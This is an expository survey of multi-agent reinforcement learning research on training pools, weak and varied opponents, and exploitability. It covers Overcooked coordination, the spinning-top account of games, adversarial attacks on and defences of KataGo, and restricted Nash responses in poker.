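Self-play scored 129 with the unfamiliar teammate and 125 with its usual ones. It had not produced a damaging private convention in this game, so varied teammates had little to correct. The teammates also differed only in how they had learned. None was deliberately weak, and nothing ensured that they called for different responses.

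Results from the original Overcooked may overstate how much agents learn from varied partners. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) exposed self-play agents during training to situations that an unknown partner might cause, and found that most failures with new partners came from never having seen such situations. Clashing conventions played a smaller part. Weak partners would then help in Overcooked for much the same reason as in the odd-move game, by leading the learner into situations that skilled play avoids. Gessler and colleagues also designed a harder version of the game in which seeing every situation is not enough to play well with a new partner. Some of its kitchens require partners to agree on a convention as they play.

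Fictitious Co-Play does badly in this harder version, with cross-play scores between 1 and 46 in six kitchens. Its scores are higher than those of plain self-play in the four hardest kitchens, where self-play's scores are negative. But Fictitious Co-Play agents score below 100 even with their own copies, so they have not learned the task well enough for their adaptability to matter much.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, reached far higher scores in the same kitchens without any pool. They asked language models to write a program that would cooperate with independently written partners. Each model could test and revise its program, but only by pairing the program with copies of itself. In every kitchen, the best model's programs scored between 137 and 218 in cross-play.

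Chirra and colleagues found that programs from different model families also worked well together, so programs cooperate not only because they come from the same model. The models also did not seem to be recalling the kitchens, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six correctly, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods. These models had learned from a great deal of human writing before they saw the game, which may help them guess what a stranger would find natural. A network that starts from random weights lacks this knowledge and has to learn about other ways of playing from its training partners.

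## Can a strategy that loses to amateurs beat a superhuman agent?

In a zero-sum game, unlike a cooperative one, the other player's mistakes help the agent. But even a strong agent may need practice against weak players, because the stronger of two players doesn't always win.

A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The players then form a single ranking, so an agent that learns to beat the best opponent will also beat everyone else. Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic, since every move loses to another. Most competitive games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. A chess grandmaster beats any beginner, but among three players of similar strength, A may usually beat B, B beat C and C beat A because of their styles.

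### The spinning-top account

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that a game's strategies form a shape like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest at middling skill because players there have many styles with different weaknesses, and it narrows again near perfect play, where styles can vary little. On this account, a very strong agent should beat all weak ones.

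"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games such as Go contain very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each strategy uses its opening moves to encode an identifying number. Once both players have read the other's number, they look up in a table which of them should lose, and that player loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. In Go, each player can use half of the board for the code and then resign if necessary, which allows cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies. All of these strategies play terribly, so the proof doesn't show that cycles disappear among strong players. If they did disappear, weak opponents would be redundant.

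The evidence for the narrow tip comes from experiments on nine games. For most of them, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far each one looked ahead and including some that tried to lose. They then computed a Nash equilibrium of the table of results, set aside the players in it as the top group, and repeated this with the rest. The groups were largest at middling skill and smaller among the weakest and strongest players. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in records of people playing Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, online.

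The account also suggests how large a training pool should be. In its simplest version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Suppose each newcomer to the pool must beat all the members and then replaces one of them. The newcomer may come from the same layer as the best members, so a small pool can cycle among strategies in that layer without improving. If the pool holds the whole layer, the newcomer has to come from a higher one. Layers shrink towards the strongest strategies, so stronger agents need smaller pools, and opponents from lower layers add nothing. In the researchers' simulations, small pools cycled, while pools above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every game.

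Real games don't have such tidy layers, and the grouping used in the experiments guarantees less. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, "trap", which beats rock but loses to paper and scissors. Trap averages −⅓ against an equal mixture of the other three, so the equilibrium never uses it and it falls into a lower group by itself. The theorem about these groups guarantees only that the best mixture of a higher group will not lose to a lower one. A developer who deploys a single agent from the higher group may therefore deploy one that, like rock, loses every time to a strategy in a lower group.

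The experiments were also unlikely to include many traps. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 strategies, and the search programs that supplied most of the players did not adapt to their opponents. The closest look at Go used only a 3×3 board.

### The attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, which at full size is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo learned the game by self-play. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it can also search ahead. Its search budget is the number of search steps, called "visits", that it makes before each move.

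Wang and colleagues trained their attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. Each attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use its internal weights. A new attacker would lose every game to the finished program, so it started against an early checkpoint. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later checkpoints and then to opponents that searched more.

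The first attack made KataGo end the game too soon. The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo evaluated the game as won and passed, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. KataGo typically predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

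KataGo had trained under the same rules used in the games it lost, and the researchers had switched off its features for human-style play. These facts count against the objection by some observers that KataGo was only following the human custom of agreeing to remove hopeless stones before counting. The weakness was shallow, though, and the attack stopped working when KataGo used 32 or more visits. With a rule against passing early, the attacker lost every game.

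Wang and colleagues next trained an attacker against KataGo with this rule in place, and it found a different weakness. The new attacker builds a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones. It then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, the attacker began the trap at move 20 and closed it at move 189. Until then, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a beginner might find. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

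This cyclic attack, named after the ring, also works when KataGo searches. The table shows results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. More visits help, but in five positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

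Yet the attacker is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it playing either colour. On a public Go server, it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games. The results therefore form a cycle, in which novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats novices. Against people, the attacker still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which may have made it lose some games. The researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

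Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to repeat the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest bot on the same server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. The flaw is therefore a general misjudgement that a person can understand and use, and does not depend on one exact sequence of moves.

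These results show that a superhuman agent can lose to a weak opponent, but they don't refute the whole spinning-top account. KataGo may be far better than people but still far from perfect play, in a part of the spinning top where cycles remain common. It may also be like rock in the four-move game, which belongs to a strong group but has one bad match-up. Either way, a developer can't assume that a strong agent has nothing to learn from weak opponents.

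### Positions that strong play does not produce

Closed rings are very rare in normal Go, so self-play gave KataGo little practice at judging them. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that its network counts the empty points next to a group by passing information along the stones. In a ring, the information would come back around and the network would count the same points twice, making the group look much safer than it is.

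Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself causes the error. They took positions with a ring and broke it by changing the colour of a single stone. This barely affected the score and did not change the best moves or which groups could survive. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

The odd-move game had a simpler version of this problem, in which the learner forgot how to answer a move that its opponent had stopped playing. In Go, the self-play opponent also shares the learner's misjudgement. Even if a ring appears on the board, a copy of KataGo evaluates it as safe too, so it has no reason to attack it.

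Greater skill may even have exposed KataGo to one kind of attack. Partway through training, the attacker captured large groups by giving up most of the board and leaving many of its own stones open to capture. This worked well against the strongest version of KataGo without search but increasingly badly against a much earlier checkpoint. The researchers suggest that the earlier checkpoint made more defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group even though it did not understand the danger either.

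### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, many of which Wu had prepared by hand. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent and added positions that online players had discovered. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 400 games against a new version that used 1,600 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this and two other defences would withstand attackers that could adapt. For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods,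 with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the new program from scratch by self-play.

In each case, the researchers then trained attackers against the defended program. The table includes an earlier result by Wang and colleagues for the May 2023 network. The last column gives the total compute used to train the attacker as a share of the compute used to train its target.

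| Defence | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All of these attackers used rings, which differed in size, position or the stones inside. The variants look much alike to a person and are equally easy to stop, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring. KataGo learned to resist the variants it had met but did not generalise well to others. The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional network did not cause the weakness, so self-play is a likely cause. The compute used to train the transformer's attacker looks high compared with the transformer's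 own because the transformer had relatively little training and the attacker's total includes the compute used to train the original attacker.

Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack on the December 2023 network. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating a position made the recapture illegal. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and worked less well against deeper search. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to the training data in February 2024. A game record on the website *Adversarial policies in Go* shows that Pelrine also beat the December 2023 network by hand, though KataGo was playing without search.

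The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and more training did not help. The original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at higher search budgets. But the defences also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. With both versions at 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of games against the one that had gone through the nine rounds.

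This experiment tested training against exploiters, but only one at a time. KataGo needed little training to defeat each attacker, but finding the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo safe, if researchers could find them with less computing power. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, might help because it searches for game situations that an agent handles badly and does not need to train an attacker. Tseng and colleagues also propose PSRO and the regularised self-play behind DeepNash, but did not try either in Go.

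KataGo has continued to improve in ordinary play. Its training site lists updates up to April 2026, including larger networks, a new optimiser and more training data, but no new defence against cyclic attacks. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how vulnerable the 2026 networks are. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks as an example of the imperfections that remain in programs trained this way.

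### Who finds such flaws

People had exposed similar gaps in a self-play agent five years before the Go attacks. In August 2017, OpenAI's bot for one-on-one Dota 2 beat several of the world's best players. But OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that Pajkatt, a professional player, won a game by buying an item, the magic wand, unusually early. The bot had never faced an opponent who did this. OpenAI added the purchase to the options the bot could use in training.

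The company then invited visitors at a tournament to beat the bot by any means they could. Over more than 1,000 games, they found three reliable methods. One was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers on the bot's side into a long chase around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell. Another was to buy items that gave an early speed advantage. The third was to land several difficult spells in the first minutes, which only skilled players managed. These strategies were mostly unconventional, but the players who used them were not necessarily weak.

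The Dota players were trying to win, and Wang and colleagues trained their attackers to win. Opponents that are merely bad aren't trying to win, so the Go attacks don't show that adding such opponents to KataGo's training would have exposed its flaws. The researchers came close to testing this when they matched KataGo against four simple programs. One made random legal moves, one made random moves near the edge of the board, one placed stones in a spiral, and one mirrored its opponent's moves.

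A checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to the random player and the edge player when it did not search. When a rule prevented it from passing early, it lost only to the mirroring program, so early passing evidently explains its losses to the other two. Even the strongest network, without search or the passing rule, lost 45% of its games as black to the edge player. None of the four programs did well once KataGo used at least four visits per move. A random opponent in the training pool could therefore have exposed the passing flaw early, with almost no extra compute.

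None of the simple programs did well against the strongest network with the passing rule in place, even though that network had the ring flaw and lost every game to the cyclic attacker. To exploit the flaw, an opponent must build a bait group, wait for KataGo to surround it, and then enclose the surrounding ring without prompting KataGo to defend it. This can take well over 100 moves, and a random player would almost never do it. The cyclic attacker learned to do it only after training specifically to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

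## Does a broader pool make an agent harder for a new attacker to beat?

Only an attacker trained specifically against KataGo found its ring flaw, so good results against a varied set of opponents don't show how an agent would fare against a new one. Researchers have trained new attackers against frozen agents in several other games, and in some cases have compared agents from pools of different sizes.

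### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained to wrestle and compete in other contests. These agents had practised for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained for only 20 million steps.

In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of games, while the attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86%. The attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

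To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the attacker in 99% of games but did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78%. The attacker had evidently won because what the runner saw disrupted its control of its own body.

In sumo, a player who falls loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the attacker did worse than ordinary trained opponents did.

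Odd behaviour was not enough to win in the running and sumo games, where an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of the time. Adding them to the pool would therefore have taught the runner almost nothing about this attack. In a penalty shoot-out, however, these opponents won up to 30–50% of games, so practice against them might have helped.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner. Training it against the attacker alone cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents prevented most of this loss. New attackers tripped both retrained runners by lying in their way, and won at least as often as the first attacker had against the original runner. As with KataGo, retraining protected against the known attack but not against a new one. The researchers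 suggested continually adding new opponents to the training pool.

### Larger pools in two simple games

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a simpler version of this idea. Their main agent trains against $n$ opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. Each opponent trains to beat the main agent, so the pool consists of exploiters rather than deliberately weak players. Every agent trains for 25 million steps, so the full run takes $n+1$ times as much compute as training the main agent alone.

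The researchers trained five main agents for each setting and three attackers against each one. They let the attackers train for up to 50 million steps and recorded how long the average attacker took to come out ahead.

In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score points by hitting each other with a light beam. The average attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps to beat agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to beat agents trained with 80 opponents. The number generally rose as the pool grew from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 opponents, but the results were noisy and the later additions made less difference.

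For a pool of 80, this protection requires about 2 billion training steps in total, but it added fewer than 15 million to the number the attacker needed. Czempin and Gleave argue that this trade-off is often tolerable because a developer can limit how many games an outsider plays against the agent. That limit would not help if the attacker had a copy of the network.

With longer training, attackers eventually beat the pool-trained agents on average, while their average score against the self-play agents fell after about 20 million steps. By the end, the self-play agents looked harder to exploit, which reversed the earlier comparison. This is weak evidence in their favour, because a real attacker could stop early or keep its best checkpoint. The self-play agents also varied widely, and some resisted attack despite training without a pool.

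The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks. Only the defender knows which one is the target, so the aggressor has to infer it from the defender's movements. Attacks failed until the researchers let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless symbols at a time. A perfect player would ignore these messages, but they can confuse a trained network.

Training against just two opponents made the aggressor much harder to attack. After 25 million steps of attack, the aggressor scored about as well as a self-play agent did against its usual opponent. Pools of 4, 8 and 16 opponents brought no clear further gain. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, so two opponents may be enough to cover them, while Laser Tag allows more variation. If so, the pool size needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game has, which is hard to know in advance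 for a game like Go.

### Fighters trained in a league

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared several training methods in the video game *Street Fighter II*, with both players controlling the same character. They froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained an attacker against it with PPO until the attacker stopped improving. The first number in each pair is for agents playing on the left of the screen and the second is for those on the right.

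| Training method | Elo | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in computer opponent only | Not listed | 99% / 99% |
| Both players learn at once, no pool | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

The paper calls these win rates "exploitability", but the lowest achievable value is about 50% rather than zero. With identical characters, even a perfect opponent should win only about half of its games against an equilibrium policy. The league agents' 94% is therefore about 44 percentage points above the minimum.

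Li and colleagues conclude that league training and PSRO can make agents more robust, and Ding repeats this conclusion in 2026, but the results give it little support. Averaged over both sides, attackers won 94% of the time against the league agents and 93.5% against agents trained without a pool, even though the league used about 14 times as many training steps and produced much higher Elo ratings. With three runs per method and uncertainties of up to five percentage points, the experiment cannot rank these methods reliably.

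Two choices in the experiment also limit how far its results apply to the wider dispute. The researchers tested one network from PSRO, although PSRO's theoretical guarantee applies to a mixture of networks. They also trained every method without the entropy bonus that Rudolph and colleagues found important for self-play. The results therefore don't show how a PSRO mixture or well-regularised self-play would have done.

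Human players also found weaknesses. The agents blocked some direct attacks, but a player who stayed on the defensive and used well-timed low kicks could beat them fairly consistently.

### Newer attacks

Attackers have been just as successful in a newer test with Pokémon battles. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play, against evenly sampled checkpoints, or against an equilibrium mixture of checkpoints. Some agents first learned to imitate human players. With a single fixed team of Pokémon, the methods were good enough to beat a professional. Yet new attackers trained for 3 million steps won about 100% of games against the top-rated agent, whether that agent's training had covered few teams or many. Because the attackers faced only the top-rated agents, the test doesn't show whether any way of choosing opponents was safer than another.

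Self-play can also make attacks less profitable without any pool. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker that trained against its own current policy. The researchers trained attackers against frozen versions of Solly from different points in training. Later versions were harder to exploit, with the attackers' gains falling to about 0.25 units per round. But these attackers used a compact network, and a stronger attacker might have gained more.

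The choice of attacker also matters when comparing defences. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tried 432 attacker settings against each of six defended agents in single-agent tasks. The strongest 5% of attackers, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little from one defence to another. If every agent faces one attacker with the same settings, as Li and colleagues recommend for a fair comparison, an agent may look safer only because those settings work poorly against it.

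Retraining against known attackers is still fragile in games with more than two parties. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested such a defence, which worked with one victim and one attacker. The defence failed when the researchers changed the density of attackers and retrained them.

### Why variety need not help

A pool can become more varied without making its agents harder to exploit. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain this with two concepts in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*. The policy hull of a pool is the set of all mixtures of its members. For example, the hull of a pool of always-rock and always-paper contains every policy that never plays scissors. Population exploitability is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture in the hull, averaged over the two players' pools.

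If both players' pools contain only always-rock, population exploitability is 1. Adding always-paper lowers it to ⅓, because the safest mixture plays rock a third of the time and paper the rest. Adding always-scissors lowers it to 0.

Adding a member to the pool can never raise population exploitability, because a mixture can give the new member zero weight. But adding one may not lower exploitability either. Suppose a pool containing only always-rock gains the "dud", the move that loses to rock, paper and scissors. The hull grows, but an opponent who plays paper still beats every mixture in it, so population exploitability stays at 1.

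Many earlier methods measured diversity by payoffs, favouring a new policy if its scores against the current opponents differed from those of the existing members and their mixtures. Yao and colleagues proved that increasing this kind of diversity is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering population exploitability.

One of their examples gives the learner stronger versions of rock, paper and scissors. Each strong move also beats the ordinary version of itself but is otherwise the same. The learner's pool contains scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and it can add one of two candidates:

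| Learner's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strong paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate 1: strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate 2: half rock, half strong rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the opponent's pool contains only rock, paper and mixtures of the two. Strong scissors then has the same scores as ordinary scissors, so it adds nothing to a measure based on payoffs. Candidate 2 has scores that no mixture of the existing members can produce, so it ranks higher on that measure.

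The preference is wrong once the opponent can also play scissors. Before either addition, the learner's safest mixture is 40% scissors, 40% strong rock and 20% strong paper, which guarantees an average of 0.2. Adding candidate 2 cannot raise that guarantee, because strong rock does at least as well against every move. Adding strong scissors lets the learner play the three strong moves equally often and guarantee ⅓, the value of the game, so its shortfall from that value drops from about 0.13 to 0.

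Candidate 2 looks diverse partly because it plays badly. Yao and colleagues warn that rewarding unusual payoffs can encourage an agent to lose on purpose. A designer could make the same mistake by filling a pool with weak agents because their results look different.

Their alternative, Policy Space Diversity PSRO, rewards a new policy for acting differently from every mixture already in the hull. It looks for the policy that maximises

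$$u(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\min_{\pi'\in H}\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(s),\pi'(s))\big].$$

Here $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the policy's average score against the opponent's current equilibrium mixture $\sigma$, and $H$ is the hull. The second term measures how much the new policy's choices differ, across the situations $s$ that arise, from those of the mixture in the hull that acts most like it. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this difference. Computing the nearest mixture exactly takes a lot of computation, so the researchers sample mixtures and use the nearest one they find.

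If each step finds the best possible policy, the hull keeps growing until it contains an equilibrium. In Leduc poker and a small version of the card game Goofspiel, the method reached lower exploitability than ordinary PSRO and two of its variants. In a larger version of Goofspiel, exploitability required too much computation to measure, but the method's final agents won between 58% and 64% of games against those of the other three methods.

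Although the counterexample proves that the older measures can mislead, they have often worked in practice. In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) rewarded new policies for having unusual payoffs. They tested the method on payoff tables from 28 games and reached nearly zero exploitability in almost all of them. For StarCraft, they needed fewer than 50 of the table's 888 agents to reach that level.

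Despite these low figures, the StarCraft agents may have been vulnerable to new attackers. In this kind of test, a best responder can only choose among the 888 agents already in the table. A newly trained attacker could play in ways that none of them does.

Low population exploitability also doesn't guarantee that a developer will deploy the safest mixture. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool contains a uniform player and an always-rock player. The pool's population exploitability is 0 because the uniform player is unexploitable. But the two players tie on average in every pairing, so every mixture of them is an equilibrium of the payoff table. PSRO could therefore choose always-rock, which has an exploitability of 1.

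### Changing weakness without changing pool size

Pool size and weakness are easy to confuse because a larger pool may also be a weaker one. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) point out in *DiffFP* that developers with a limited budget have to cut short the training of each new best response, which fills the pool with under-trained policies. Czempin and Gleave avoided this problem by giving every opponent the full amount of training, but they varied only the number of opponents, not their skill.

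Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *Pick Your Battles*, come closest to separating the two. They trained groups of four agents and changed only which members practised against each other. In one version, each agent trained only against members that were beating it, and in another, only against members it was already beating. In simple games, focusing on stronger opponents made agents less exploitable, while focusing on weaker ones made them better at exploiting others.

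A game described by Perez Nieves and colleagues suggests that an agent may miss useful strategies if it trains only against opponents it already beats. The game adds a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the others but wins only 0.4 points. An agent that plays rock and trains only against a scissors player earns 1 point by staying with rock, so it has no reason to discover the fourth move. Against a paper player, the fourth move would turn a loss into a win. Yet Perez Nieves and colleagues also argue that weak agents can be stepping stones to stronger ones, so ignoring them entirely may be a mistake.

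Garnelo and colleagues did not settle the question for new attackers. "Weaker" in their experiment meant weaker than the learner at that moment, and all four agents kept learning. They also scored the groups against other trained groups and known strategies instead of training an attacker against each one. The lessons from simple games did not all carry over to StarCraft, where they compared five training schedules:

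| Who trains against whom | Average win rate of best agent | Diversity of units built |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone against everyone | 47% | 39% |
| Three agents in a cycle, one against all | 46% | 29% |
| Each agent against itself | 44% | 0% |
| Each agent against those it beats, among the group's equilibrium members | 43% | 3% |
| All four agents in a cycle | 30% | 12% |

The most diverse group did best, but the group with no measured diversity scored within three points of it and well above the four-agent cycle. Every group also faced at least one test opponent that none of its agents could beat.

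None of these studies keeps pool size fixed, varies how weak the members are, and then trains a new attacker against the resulting agents. A direct test would train agents with equally large pools and the same total computing power, replace some members of one pool with early checkpoints or random players, and then tune attackers separately for each agent.

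## Can an agent profit from weak opponents and stay safe against strong ones?

Garnelo and colleagues' results suggest that a developer may have to choose between an agent that exploits weak opponents well and one that is hard to exploit. Even in rock-paper-scissors, an agent can profit from an opponent who always plays rock only by abandoning uniform random play, which no opponent can exploit.

### One changed setting in a card game

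Ananda Kumar trained agents for the two-player card game Exploding Kittens, in which a player who draws the Exploding Kitten without a Defuse card loses. The pool for one agent held 30 fixed opponents, including a random player, a rule-based bot and networks trained earlier with other learning methods. It also held frozen copies of the learner, with a new one added every 10,000 games. As the copies accumulated, reaching about 125 by the end of training, a form of PFSP that could choose any opponent in the pool tended to choose the fixed ones less often.

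A second agent had the same pool and starting point, but at least 40% of match choices had to be fixed opponents. Fixed opponents were sometimes picked in the other choices too, so they made up 58–60% of the games late in training. The table compares the checkpoints of each agent that reached a final tournament of 20.

| Measure | No minimum | At least 40% fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models' average score against the agent | 14.8% | 7.3% |
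| Win rate against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Win rate against the rule-based bot | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Average rank among the 20 trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 |

The ranks depend on how many opponents each agent beat. Ranking the same agents by a rating based on all their games makes the decline larger, from 10.8 to 18.7.

The random player and the rule-based bot were in the training pool, so the improvement against them is weak evidence, as it was in Singh's paint game. The language models were not in the pool, so the result against them is more informative, but they were weak players. One won 50% of its games against the random player and the other won 66%. The experiment suggests that fixed opponents can prepare an agent for unfamiliar weak play but make it somewhat worse against strong play. Ananda Kumar trained no attacker, so it is unclear which agent was more exploitable.

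The evidence is also limited. Each training recipe used one random seed, and the second agent's three surviving checkpoints came from a single run, so their agreement is little indication of what another run would produce.

The tournament winner suggests that the trade-off may be avoidable. It was trained with different teachers, a different pool and no minimum, and it beat all 19 other agents. It won 92.2% of its games against the language models, compared with 92.5–92.8% for the three checkpoints trained with the minimum, a difference well within the margin of error. However, it did worse against the random player, winning 89.3% compared with about 94%.

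### Putting a price on risk

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, gave a precise account of the trade-off. Suppose that an agent has a model $m$ of its opponent but does not fully trust it. Before each game, a hidden coin toss decides whether the opponent must follow the model, with probability $p$, or may play as well as it can. The agent's equilibrium policy in this altered game is a restricted Nash response. It is the policy $\pi$ that maximises

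$$p\,v(\pi,m)+(1-p)\min_{\pi'}v(\pi,\pi').$$

The first term is the agent's score against the model, and the second is its score against a best responder. At $p=0$ the solution is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model.

An example is rock-paper-scissors with an opponent model that always plays rock. Starting from uniform play, the agent can move a small probability $e$ from scissors to paper. This gains $2e$ against rock, because the agent wins more often and loses less often, but adds only $e$ to exploitability. With weight $p$ on the gain and $1-p$ on exploitability, the change is worthwhile if $2pe > (1-p)e$, or $p > ⅓$. Once the agent has stopped playing scissors, it can play paper more often only by playing rock less often. Moving probability $e$ from rock to paper gains $e$ and adds $2e$ to exploitability, so it is worthwhile only if $p > ⅔$.

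| Trust in the model, $p$ | Rock / paper / scissors | Score against always-rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ⅓ | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| Between ⅓ and ⅔ | ⅓ / ⅔ / 0 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Above ⅔ | 0 / 1 / 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle policy gets two-thirds of the possible profit with a third of the possible risk. A simpler compromise, playing uniformly in two-thirds of rounds and choosing paper in the rest, has the same exploitability, ⅓, but wins only ⅓ per round. Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response (with $p$ above 0) does at least as well against the model as any other policy that is no more exploitable. A better policy would raise the first term of the formula without lowering the second.

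In some games, an agent cannot profit from weak opponents and also stay safe against strong ones. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that each extra unit of profit in this game adds one unit of risk.

The formula also describes a training pool. If a fixed weak opponent plays a share $p$ of the games and a perfectly reacting exploiter plays the rest, the learner's best policy is the restricted Nash response to the weak opponent. This is why the "dud" distorted play only when it filled more than half of the games. The right number of weak opponents therefore depends on how likely the agent is to meet them and how much it can gain from their mistakes.

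Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They built a best response and a restricted response to each of seven poker programs, then played every response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. One of the seven was A60, a failed experimental program that loses heavily to a player who knows its strategy. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

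| Policy | Against A60 | Average against the other seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium program | 93 | 51 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 7 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 |

The restricted response kept about a quarter of the best response's profit and avoided the enormous losses the best response suffered against other opponents. But it gave up most of what the near-equilibrium program won from those opponents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often A60 turns up. On average over all eight opponents, including the intended target, four of the seven restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program, though three of the four won only 1 to 3 units more.

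### Staking only what an opponent has given away

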